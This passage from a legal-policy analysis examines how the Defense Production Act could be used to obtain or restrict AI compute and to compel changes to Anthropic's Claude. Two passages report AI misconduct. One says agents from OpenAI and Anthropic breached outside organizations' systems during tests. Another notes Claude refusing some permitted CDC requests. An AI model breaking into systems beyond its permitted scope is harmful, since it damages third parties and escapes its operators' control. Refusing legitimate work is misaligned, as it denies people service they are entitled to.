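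Money is a bigger obstacle. Congress put $588 million into the DPA Fund in fiscal 2024, and Dodge gave the price of an Nvidia H100, then a leading accelerator, as up to $30,000. At that price, the whole appropriation would have bought 19,600 H100s and left nothing for servers, buildings, electricity or the fund's other projects. Dodge cited an estimate that Microsoft needed 160,000 chips, in 20,000 servers, just to add ChatGPT to its Bing search engine. Dodge therefore asked Congress to enlarge the fund and permit spending several hundred million dollars on accelerators.

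Dodge acknowledged that the purchases could displace important private uses of the same chips, citing a Government Accountability Office report in which experts gave the example of a company that makes lifesaving medical equipment. Dodge expected the pressure to ease as manufacturers opened new factories. Until then, the public cloud would have increased the government's share of the accelerators without increasing the total supply.

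Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an earlier case for using the Act, with more weight on national security. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021), a former military appeals judge, suggested that officials could reserve some general-purpose chip production, give government work priority on commercial clouds, and make sure that data centers had electricity in a crisis. He thought the strongest powers might best be kept for an emergency, such as a war or a sudden AI breakthrough by another country, but he wanted the government, companies and universities to settle beforehand how the Act would work for AI.

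Much of Baker's paper is about legal questions a company might raise. The Act clearly lets the government require a company to perform an existing contract first. Baker found it less clear that the government can force a company to accept a new one, because section 101 refers to performance "under contracts or orders", which could mean contracts already made.

The section's next words weaken this objection, since they let the president "require acceptance and performance" by anyone capable of the work. Commerce's rules also require companies to accept rated orders for things they normally supply. It would therefore be fairly safe for the government to order standard servers and ordinary cloud time. A supplier would have more room to object to an order for a custom chip or a new kind of secure data center.

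Baker also pointed out that nobody has clearly defined a fair price in an emergency. A rated customer pays what a comparable customer would pay, but a cloud company and the government could disagree about which customer is comparable, because one that commits to three years usually pays much less per hour than one that needs the same machine tomorrow.

Officials may not have to compel companies to provide capacity. Baker thought that the Biden administration had achieved much of what it wanted in vaccine production by consulting companies and making clear in advance that it would use the Act. A cloud company that expected a rated order might offer the Pentagon capacity first, because a negotiated deal would let it choose which machines to give up and when, and so limit the harm to its other customers.

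### Electricity and section 101(c)

Accelerators need electricity, and new data centers often have to wait for it. Section 101(c) of the Act provides a separate authority over energy supplies. To use it, officials must find that the materials, equipment or services they want are scarce, critical and essential for producing, transporting or conserving energy, or for building energy facilities. They must also find that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without using this authority. They do not need a separate finding about a national defense program.

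Until March 2026, the government needed two departments to use section 101(c). The Secretary of Energy decided whether the items were critical and essential, and the Secretary of Commerce then gave the order. President Trump ended this arrangement on 13 March with an order published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump's order also made clear that a secretary who already holds a delegated power does not need to ask the president before using it under the national energy emergency declared in 2025.

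The Energy Department can now put an order for a power plant's transformers ahead of other orders without going through Commerce. The Energy Department's procedures, *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), direct officials to check whether a request for a rating could use section 101(c) instead of the usual route. The procedures treat allocation more cautiously, as "an extraordinary request" that must involve the department's senior leaders.

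On 8 September, President Trump issued another White House order, also titled *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), which lets a third secretary, the Secretary of the Interior, use section 101(c) independently. Disputes between secretaries about energy go to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that promotes energy production. The National Security Council joins in when such a dispute involves military operations or national defense infrastructure, which could include a military data center's power supply.

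Section 101(c) can speed up the power plant or transmission line that a data center needs. It would be hard to use for accelerators, because they consume energy rather than produce it. It also fits poorly with Baker's suggestion that the government might direct electricity to server farms, because moving electricity from a factory to a data center does not increase the supply. The government used this authority to direct energy sales during California's energy crisis of 2000–2001, but it did so to keep a utility supplied so that it could serve its customers. Officials who wanted to favor a data center over other users would more likely need section 101(a) and an approved defense program.

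Ratings on electrical equipment have the same drawback as ratings on chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, American manufacturers cannot meet the demand for transformers and circuit breakers, and customers face long waits. If a coal plant gets a rated transformer first, a solar farm or a data center may get one later. The government could ease the national shortage somewhat by putting American buyers ahead of foreign ones, but only for equipment made in the United States, and the country imports much of what it uses.

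The Energy Department also has a way to obtain accelerators that does not depend on section 101(c). Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, can issue ratings for its own programs, and the contractors that run its laboratories can use those ratings to buy equipment. The laboratories already rely on supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. A weapons program that needed more accelerators could probably rate the order as it would an order for any other part.

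### Buying capacity with a larger budget

A rated order is still a purchase, so the government needs money as well as priority. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. That is far more than the DPA Fund has ever offered for computing, and about 78 times the $588 million that Congress put into the fund in fiscal 2024.

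The largest part appears to be the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal initiative, which DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* described. The Pentagon would build data centers secure enough for classified work at several sites and fill them with accelerators and AI supercomputers, to replace the scattered clusters its offices have been buying. Another $4.2 billion would go to a new program, Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

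Congress had not approved the $46 billion by late November 2026 and seemed unlikely to. The administration had put the money in a $350 billion package that it wanted to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. President Trump renewed his call for the package on 12 November, but it was unclear whether enough Republicans would support it (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026). A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

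Rogers left open the possibility of a smaller bill to pay for military operations in Venezuela and Iran. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the regular defense budget, prioritizing missile defense, drones and munitions. It is unclear whether any of that money would fund AI data centers.

If Congress provided the full $29.5 billion, a priority rating would have a much larger effect on other customers. If the Pentagon spent half of it on accelerators at $30,000 each, it could buy about 490,000, or nearly 15 months of the hypothetical supplier's output. A rating with early delivery dates would then delay every other customer's orders by more than a year.

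The Pentagon would have little reason to demand such dates, because it would also have to build the data centers. It could order accelerators for delivery over several years, as each building was ready, which would give manufacturers time to expand. A large multiyear order can persuade TSMC or a memory maker to build another factory, which a rating on existing output cannot do. The Pentagon would probably put DO ratings on the contracts anyway, as it routinely does, but it would need them only if a delivery fell behind.

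The Army is trying a cheaper approach. In late November 2026 it offered private companies long leases on land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, as Wilkins reported in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military Bases* (2026). The companies would pay for the data centers, and the Army will only consider proposals in which they also build power plants.

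## Could the Act steer compute away from risky training?

A government order for cloud time takes accelerators away from other customers. Officials could deliberately place a rated order where it would delay a training run they considered dangerous. They could also use the allocation power to restrict who may buy accelerators or what a data center may do with them. Or they could try to treat a developer's stock of chips as hoarding, which section 102 forbids.

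A rated order has the firmest legal basis, but it can only delay a training run. An allocation order could stop one if officials could show that stopping it promotes the national defense. Section 102 hardly fits AI training.

### Filling a cluster with government work

In this invented example, a developer rents 100,000 accelerators from a cloud company for a 60-day training run, which needs 6 million accelerator-days. On the day the run is due to start, the cloud company has to give the Pentagon 60,000 of the accelerators for 90 days to fill a rated order.

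The developer trains on the other 40,000. By the end of day 90 it has completed 3.6 million accelerator-days. It then has all 100,000 again and finishes the remaining 2.4 million in 24 days. The run ends on day 114, which is 54 days late.

The Pentagon has to pay for 129.6 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $259 million, or $4.8 million for each day of delay. Each extra dollar per hour would add about $130 million.

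The delay depends heavily on what the developer can do with the machines it has left. Engineers set up a large run for a particular number of linked accelerators, and they may be unable to continue it on 40 percent of them. If the developer had to wait for the full cluster, it would finish on day 150, 90 days late. If it trained on the remaining 40,000 until day 30 and then moved the run to another cluster of 100,000, it would finish on day 78, 18 days late.

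A delay of 54 days might give officials time to test an earlier version of the model, or the developer time to fix a security flaw. But the rated order would not require anyone to do either, and afterward the developer could train the same model with the same safeguards.

Officials would also need a real use for the machines, such as searching hospital and power-grid software for security flaws. An agency could not order them solely to keep them from being used for risky training.

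The cloud company would still choose whose work to delay, so a company with several large clusters could fill the order from a different cluster and let the risky training run continue. The Pentagon could specify 60,000 closely linked accelerators, but it would need a technical reason. A developer that trained in its own data center and rented nothing to outsiders could refuse the order unless Commerce overrode the refusal.

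Officials may be tempted to use priority ratings to pressure companies. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, citing a Washington Post report, said that Pentagon leaders considered using the Act to get Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang after he resigned as chief executive in November 2026. One person familiar with the discussions suggested that officials could force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reported that an unnamed Pentagon official denied that any such conversations took place.

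Nobody appears to have placed an order of this kind. An order meant only to punish a company or stop its research would lack the defense need that section 101 requires. A company might still give in to the threat of one, because a court could take weeks to rule and angering the government could hurt the company's business with it.

### New chips and installed chips

Ratings on new chips would not affect the run in the example. Even if the Pentagon bought every accelerator Nvidia could supply for a year, the 100,000 already in the cluster would keep working and the developer would finish on time.

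The effect would come later, when the developer wanted to train a larger model. Suppose its next model needs 18 million accelerator-days, and it had planned to train for 60 days on 300,000 accelerators. If it has only 100,000 and cannot buy or rent more, training takes 180 days. Control over new chips could therefore slow the growth of training runs over a year or two, but it would be extremely expensive if the government had to buy the chips itself.

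Officials can affect a training run that is about to begin only by controlling the use of machines already installed. They can order cloud time, as in the example, or restrict how the owner uses the data center, which requires the allocation power.

### What an allocation order can do

Under section 101(a)(2), the president may allocate materials, services and facilities without buying anything. This is the main practical difference from a rating, which is always attached to a contract or order. Baker called the wording of the allocation power "broad, if not breathtaking" and thought its breadth might make presidents hesitate to use it.

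Commerce's rules are more definite. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* lists three types of order.

| Type | What Commerce orders | Possible use for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | A company must reserve goods or capacity for rated orders that officials expect | A cloud company keeps 60,000 accelerators free for a cyber-defense program | Officials must expect real orders |
| Directive | A company must take, or refrain from, particular actions | A cloud company may not run training jobs above a certain size | Officials must connect the ban to a shortage affecting national defense |
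| Allotment | A specific defense use may receive no more than a set amount | Weapons laboratories may receive up to 50,000 accelerators in a year | It limits commercial training only if every buyer needs an allotment |

A set-aside could delay a training run at less cost to the government than a rated order would. The cloud company would have to hold the accelerators in reserve, and the allocation rules do not provide for payment until a rated order arrives. If no order came, the company would have strong grounds to complain that officials had used the set-aside to keep its machines idle.

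The directive is the best fit for stopping a run outright. Commerce's examples include orders to stop or reduce production of an item and to "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities". As written, that could cover using a data center for training. The company would also have fewer grounds for refusing than with a rated order, because the allocation rules have no exception for a data center that a company uses only for its own work. A company that could not fully comply would have to explain why and do as much as it could.

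Commerce may use allocation only when supply is too short for ratings to meet national defense requirements, or when ratings threaten a severe and prolonged disruption of the normal economy. Because both conditions are about supply, officials who thought a training run was dangerous but had no unmet need for its accelerators could not satisfy either one.

Commerce must also prepare a plan that describes the shortage, the purpose of the order, its dates and its effect on the civilian market. Every allocation order needs a specific end date, so an open-ended ban on large training runs would fail, although Commerce could presumably issue another order when the first expired.

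The rules also require Commerce to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, so that none has to give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market". This makes it hard to target a single training run. Suppose Commerce needs 60,000 accelerators, and four cloud companies have 500,000 between them. An equal share would be 12 percent from each. A company with 100,000 accelerators would give up 12,000, and a run on its remaining 88,000 would take 68 days, so the delay would fall from 54 days to 8.

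Commerce wrote these limits, and they go further than the Act. It could amend them, but under section 101(d) it would have to use federal rulemaking, which normally includes public notice and comment. A training run due to start next week would probably finish before the new rule took effect.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The government's largest use of allocation under the Act was during the Korean War, when it divided steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian production. At first the National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency, issued separate orders for particular materials and activities. In October 1950, for example, it banned the construction of bowling alleys, dance halls and other places of amusement to save building materials. It also cut the amount of aluminum and copper that manufacturers could use in civilian goods.

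These separate orders did not guarantee that each defense program would get the metal it needed. On 1 July 1951 the government replaced many of them with the Controlled Materials Plan, based on the Second World War system of the same name. It worked by quarters:

1. Agencies such as the Defense Department estimated how many tons of each metal their programs would need.
2. A central office compared the total with expected production and divided the supply among the agencies.
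3. Each agency gave its main contractors allotments, and the contractors passed part of these on to their own suppliers.
4. Manufacturers put an allotment number on their orders, and mills had to accept those orders up to set limits.

Makers of ordinary civilian products also received allotments, usually from the National Production Authority. A manufacturer with no allotment could get very little metal, so officials could restrict an activity by allotting it less metal. The plan ended on 30 June 1953, when supplies had improved, and a narrower system for military and atomic energy programs replaced it.

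A similar plan for compute would have to measure accelerator-hours. The 60-day run in the example uses 144 million, so a developer allotted 72 million a quarter would need at least two quarters to finish it. Allotting new chips would limit training much less, because a developer can use the same accelerators for years, whereas a car maker used up its steel and had to ask for more.

Accelerator-hours are also harder to compare than tons of copper. A new chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so officials would have to adjust the allotments for each chip model. They would also need to know what customers were running, and cloud companies often do not know this in detail.

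The plan is a good precedent for controlling a whole industry's use of a scarce input, but a weaker one for stopping dangerous work. The National Production Authority restricted bowling alleys because the military and defense factories needed the materials, and it did not have to show that bowling was harmful.

### Allocation since the Korean War

Recent uses of the allocation power have greatly weakened one argument that a company might raise against an allocation order, which is that the power has long gone unused. Baker listed that argument in 2021, writing that the executive branch appeared not to have used allocation since the Korean War, apart from a program that earmarks civilian aircraft for military emergencies. But in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency had already used the power to keep respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves in the United States unless it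 approved their export. Commerce issued an allocation order on battery scrap and tungsten in 2026.

President Trump first issued the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on 30 July 2026, covering minerals that companies can recover from scrap. A week later, Commerce followed with a directive under the allocation rules (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues of the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026). Sellers of tungsten scrap and "black mass" (shredded lithium-ion battery scrap) must make all their monthly sales to US persons unless Commerce grants an exception, according to Miller (2026) in *BIS Issues Final Rule Restricting Tungsten and Black Mass Exports*.

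The order took effect on 27 August 2026 and is due to last a year, but Title I expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A seller who needs an export license must still get one, even with approval under the order, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026).

The scrap order matters for AI mainly because Commerce restricted an entire trade without ordering any scrap for the government. Commerce could try the same with accelerators by requiring companies to sell them only to certain buyers. But the scrap order limits who can buy the material, and American buyers can use it as they like. Its purpose is to increase the supply available to American industry, so an order to withhold accelerators from developers would need another justification.

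### The limit in section 101(b)

Section 101(b) limits how far the government can use these powers over the "general distribution" of a material among civilian buyers. Before officials can control it, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defense requirements for the material without disrupting its normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

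The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the limit more broadly, as a condition on any use of Title I. The statute does not support that reading, and neither does normal practice, since the president does not make these findings for the Pentagon's routine rated orders.

Congress did not define "general distribution". A directive to one cloud company about one cluster is probably too narrow to count. An order determining which companies in the country could buy accelerators would clearly count. Orders to the three or four largest cloud companies are harder to classify, because they would affect most of the market but would not apply to many smaller suppliers.

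It is also unclear whether the Act's definition of "material", which covers accelerators, covers cloud computing. The definition includes "services ancillary to the use of" products, and a lawyer could argue that renting out accelerators is such a service.

Cloud time is probably better read as a service in its own right, since the customer buys computing time and usually never owns or touches the hardware. Congress also listed materials, services and facilities separately in section 101(a), but mentioned only materials in the limit in 101(b). A similar limit in section 101(c), on energy, covers all three, which suggests that Congress would have named services in 101(b) if it had wanted to protect the market for them there.

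The government would therefore need presidential findings to control accelerator sales nationwide but, oddly, might not need them to control rentals of the same accelerators. Careful officials would get the findings anyway, since a court might disagree about the definition.

The findings can be short. In the July 2026 determination, President Trump repeated the two statutory findings almost word for word, after a few sentences about inadequate supplies and dependence on imports. He could describe advanced accelerators in much the same way, because most are made abroad and customers have bought much of the output in advance.

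The government could make the required finding about hardship if it wanted the accelerators for a defense program, but not if it simply wanted to ban their use in training. The finding has to concern defense requirements for the material, and officials who want nobody to use the accelerators have no such requirement. They would have to argue instead that a narrower order did not control general distribution, or that it dealt only with services.

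Section 701(e) would also require any plan to allocate accelerators to give small businesses, as far as practicable, a fair share in proportion to what they normally receive. Officials might prefer to send all the chips to a few large developers with good security, but start-ups could object that they had lost their share.

Section 101(c) does not offer an easier way to stop a training run by cutting off the data center's electricity. To justify a shutdown as energy conservation, officials would have to show that whatever they were allocating was essential to conserving energy, which accelerators plainly are not.

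### Would the hoarding ban apply?

Section 102 forbids anyone to accumulate designated scarce materials beyond the reasonable demands of business, personal or home consumption, or for resale above prevailing market prices. The president must publish each designation in the Federal Register before the ban applies.

The first Trump administration used this section in March 2020 for masks, ventilators and other medical supplies. A few days later, federal agents found that a Brooklyn man had about 192,000 N95 respirators. The government sent them to medical workers in New York and New Jersey and said it would pay him the pre-pandemic market price.

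If the president designated accelerators, the hoarding ban might apply to a speculator who had filled a warehouse with them. It might also apply to a developer that tried to keep accelerators from competitors by buying far more than it could power in the next few years. A developer running 100,000 accelerators day and night would have an easy defense, because its business was using all of them.

Officials could try to argue that a dangerous training run is not a "reasonable" business demand. Section 102 gives them a little room to do so, because it lets the president set conditions on accumulation beyond reasonable demands. However, hoarding ordinarily means keeping more than one needs, and a project's danger does not change how many chips it requires. The hoarding ban also covers only materials, so it probably would not apply to a developer that had reserved a lot of cloud time.

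### Can a limit on training promote the national defense?

Officials have to connect any allocation order, including a directive, to the national defense. Suppose, for example, the Department of Homeland Security concludes that a planned model could probably break into power plant control systems with little human help, and that operators need six months to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

The government could argue that delaying the run is critical infrastructure protection, which Congress included in the definition of national defense. Protection does not always require producing something. Congress also stated in section 2 that officials should use the Act to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks, and a model that anyone could use to attack a power plant would increase that vulnerability.

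The word "conditions" in section 101(a)(2) also helps the case for using the Act this way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government in a dispute over the terms on which Anthropic supplies its models. If the president can attach conditions to loosen a developer's restrictions, a lawyer could argue that he can also attach them to make a developer more careful.

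Officials could cite recent incidents as evidence that an AI system can damage other companies' computers even when its developer does not intend it to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

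The incidents support tighter control of tests more directly than they support a limit on training. The companies were running models they had already trained, and better isolation might have prevented the break-ins. But some training methods also have a model carry out tasks with software tools, and a model with internet access could attack an outside system during that training.

The argument against using the Act this way begins with Congress's purpose, since the findings in section 2 are mostly about whether American industry can supply what the country needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) also defined allocation as controlling the distribution of materials, services or facilities for a defense purpose, and an order that leaves 100,000 accelerators idle does not distribute them to anyone.

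The government could answer that Commerce's rules expressly allow directives to stop production or prohibit the use of a facility. But these orders normally free up resources for another use. A manufacturer might have to stop making cars to build trucks for the Army, or stop using copper in lamps so that an ammunition plant can have it. The rules are therefore weak evidence that Congress authorized bans for safety reasons.

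The Act gives officials no standard for deciding which training runs are too dangerous. It has no threshold for a model's size or abilities, no required tests, and no procedure for developers to show that their safeguards are good enough. Export controls, by contrast, come with a licensing system. Commerce could write safety conditions into a directive, but it would then be using a law about industrial supply to create a licensing system for AI. A court might require clearer authority from Congress under the major questions doctrine.

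There is also a broader objection. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticized presidents of both parties for using an ever-expanding definition of national defense to intervene in the economy. He was concerned mainly with subsidies. A power to stop private research because criminals might later misuse the result would be a greater intrusion than a subsidy, and it could apply just as well to encryption software or drones.

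The legal case against using the Act simply to ban risky training is stronger. Protecting critical infrastructure is a national defense purpose, but a power to "allocate" does not easily cover forbidding an activity when nobody else needs the resources. Courts may accept a broad reading in a severe emergency, but officials should not count on it.

An order that moved the accelerators to protective work would be easier to defend. In the power-plant example, Commerce could direct the cloud company to make 60,000 accelerators available for six months to find and fix the weaknesses in the control systems. The developer's training run would slow down or wait while operators made the repairs. The order would serve a defense program, respond to a shortage and have an end date. It could still be challenged if the repairs needed only 5,000 accelerators.

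An order would also be easier to defend if an AI system were already attacking hospitals from a particular data center, because shutting the system down would immediately protect critical infrastructure. But that order would restrict running a model rather than training one, and the government could probably seek an emergency court order under computer-crime law without using the Act.

### Moving the work elsewhere

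A lawful order might still fail because the developer could train somewhere else. Moving the model itself takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters and the extra numbers needed to resume training might take up about 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over three hours. The training data may be much larger, but developers often keep copies in several places.

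Finding another cluster of the right size is harder, and a displaced developer might have to pay another customer to give up its place. The developer would have less trouble if many copies of its model attempted tasks separately during training, because it could spread much of that work across smaller data centers.

Commerce could try to prevent such a move by issuing a directive to every large cloud company in the country. It would then need much more information about customers' work and would find it harder to argue that the order affected only one cluster. A restriction on one developer would also leave its competitors free to train similar models.

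The Act's ratings and allocation orders do not bind foreign cloud companies abroad, so an American developer could still rent accelerators from a company in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025 the United States agreed to allow large exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. In December 2025 the Trump administration also approved sales of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China.

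Export controls give Commerce a more direct way to limit foreign clusters, because sellers need licenses to send advanced chips to certain destinations. In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill that would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and senators included a version in their annual defense bill. Tracking could help officials learn where chips went, but would not by itself show what a customer was training on them.

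A directive like the one on tungsten scrap could keep new accelerators in the United States. But American developers would have more chips for training, including for the runs officials wanted to slow. State and local limits on new data centers are likely to restrict future capacity more directly. New York has imposed a one-year moratorium on building them, and at least 100 municipalities have adopted bans, according to LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Financial Times report.

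In the same report, President Trump threatened a "huge tax" on companies that build data centers abroad. Such a tax could make it more expensive for developers to move their training out of the country. But his aim was to get more data centers built in the United States and stay ahead of China in AI, so his administration seems unlikely to use the Act to hold back American training runs.

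## Can a developer be forced to supply or change a model?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. The government never placed an order under the Act, so no court has decided whether it could have. The government could probably have made Anthropic serve the military ahead of other customers. It would have had more trouble removing the limits in Anthropic's contracts, and much more trouble making the company train a different model.

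### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

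That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

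Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out with its product. Under Secretary Emil Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. He said company leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

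The government had a real concern about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) criticized almost everything the government did but accepted that such a supplier could become a single point of failure during an operation.

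On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of defense work. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, a senior official described a more drastic version, in which Anthropic would have to adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Claude was then the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work.

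Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, though the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws for the designation, and Anthropic sued under both. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under one of them and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, which is broader. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United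 States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### What the government might demand

The government could order very different things from a developer. The main legal question is whether the developer already sells what the government wants.

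| Demand | Existing or new product? | Most useful words in section 101(a) | Main grounds for refusal under DPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier access to the existing service | Existing | Performance "shall take priority" | None, if the buyer accepts the usual terms |
| The same model without contractual limits | Disputed | "Acceptance and performance"; allocation "upon such conditions" | Buyer rejects the regular terms; item not supplied |
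| A retrained model | Probably new | "Acceptance and performance"; allocation of "services" | Item not supplied or service not performed |
| Access for safety testing | Existing if the model is on sale; otherwise disputed | Performance "shall take priority"; "acceptance and performance" | Buyer rejects the regular terms; item made only for the company's own use |

Commerce can override all of these grounds for refusal, but the Pentagon cannot. An override would only remove a company's defense under the DPAS rules. It would not expand the president's power under section 101(a).

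### Earlier access to the existing service

The government regularly uses priority ratings, including for software and information technology. Rozenshtein considered this power well established. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, a rated order could require it to answer an agency's requests before those of other customers.

Under a priority rating, the agency would still be buying Claude on Anthropic's usual terms, including the usage policy. A rating would therefore not have addressed the Pentagon's complaint, because the military already had Claude and wanted to use it in two more ways.

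### The same model without contractual limits

Rozenshtein thought this was the demand the Pentagon was most likely making. The government could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms, because deleting two clauses from a contract changes neither the model's parameters nor its abilities.

The California court's findings support this argument. The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. The company cannot see the military's prompts. If Anthropic had dropped the two clauses, the Pentagon would have gone on using the same model.

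Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service it sells. It does not offer any customer a version of Claude that they may use for autonomous killing, so the Pentagon would be ordering something the company does not supply.

Anthropic could also rely on the DPAS rule that lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The government might argue that these terms were not fixed, since the company had already written a looser policy for the military and offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. But the two disputed limits had been in the military policy from the beginning, so Anthropic probably has the better argument unless Commerce overrides the refusal.

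The government could instead try the allocation power and impose the new terms as "conditions" that section 101(a) permits. Rozenshtein thought this argument arguably favored the government, though Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk".

The allocation argument is harder to make under Commerce's rules than under the statute, because the rules tie allocation to a supply problem. The Pentagon did not face a shortage of Claude. Computing capacity to run the model can be scarce, but permission to use it for surveillance is not scarce in the same sense. To use allocation here, officials would have to amend the rules or persuade a court that the president can act directly under the statute.

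Even if the government won completely, the military might not get what it wanted, because a model can refuse a task that the contract allows. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners had to work with the government to fix the problem. If the military's version refused to choose targets, officials would need a different model as well as a different contract.

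### A retrained model

A developer has to train a model further to remove its trained refusals, which produces a new set of parameters. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it cannot update Claude like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The government did not rebut this evidence.

This makes it hard to describe a retrained Claude as the existing product, and the D.C. Circuit's decision makes it harder. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation, within the meaning of the procurement law, by training restrictions into it. By that reasoning, retraining Claude to remove the restrictions would presumably also change its design.

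The government would then need to show that section 101(a) lets it order a new product. Baker, the former military appeals judge, read the section more narrowly, writing that if Congress wanted to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, the law should clearly say so. He reported that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, believe they already have this power.

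The Act's wording offers some support to both sides. The president may require acceptance by "any person he finds to be capable" of performing the contract. This favors the agencies, because a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. But the same sentence grants this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A court could conclude that Congress wanted to stop companies from refusing orders to avoid giving them priority, and did not mean to let officials design new products for them.

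DPAS supports the narrower reading to some extent, since a company may normally refuse an order for something it does not supply. But Commerce can override that refusal, which suggests the department thinks it can sometimes insist. The General Motors ventilator contract did not settle the question.

The government could also argue that it is ordering a development service, because the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. But the definition only covers what counts as a service, and does not establish that the government can make a company perform one it does not offer.

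Amodei has said that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to provide custom models to national security customers, according to TechInformed. The government could therefore argue that tailoring models is a service the company already performs. A defense consultant suggested to Axios that the custom work could instead help Anthropic resist an order, because Claude was custom-built for sensitive government work and was not the kind of commercial product whose production the Act can speed up. The work probably weakens any claim that Anthropic never tailors models, but adapting a model for classified networks is very different from removing safeguards that the company considers essential.

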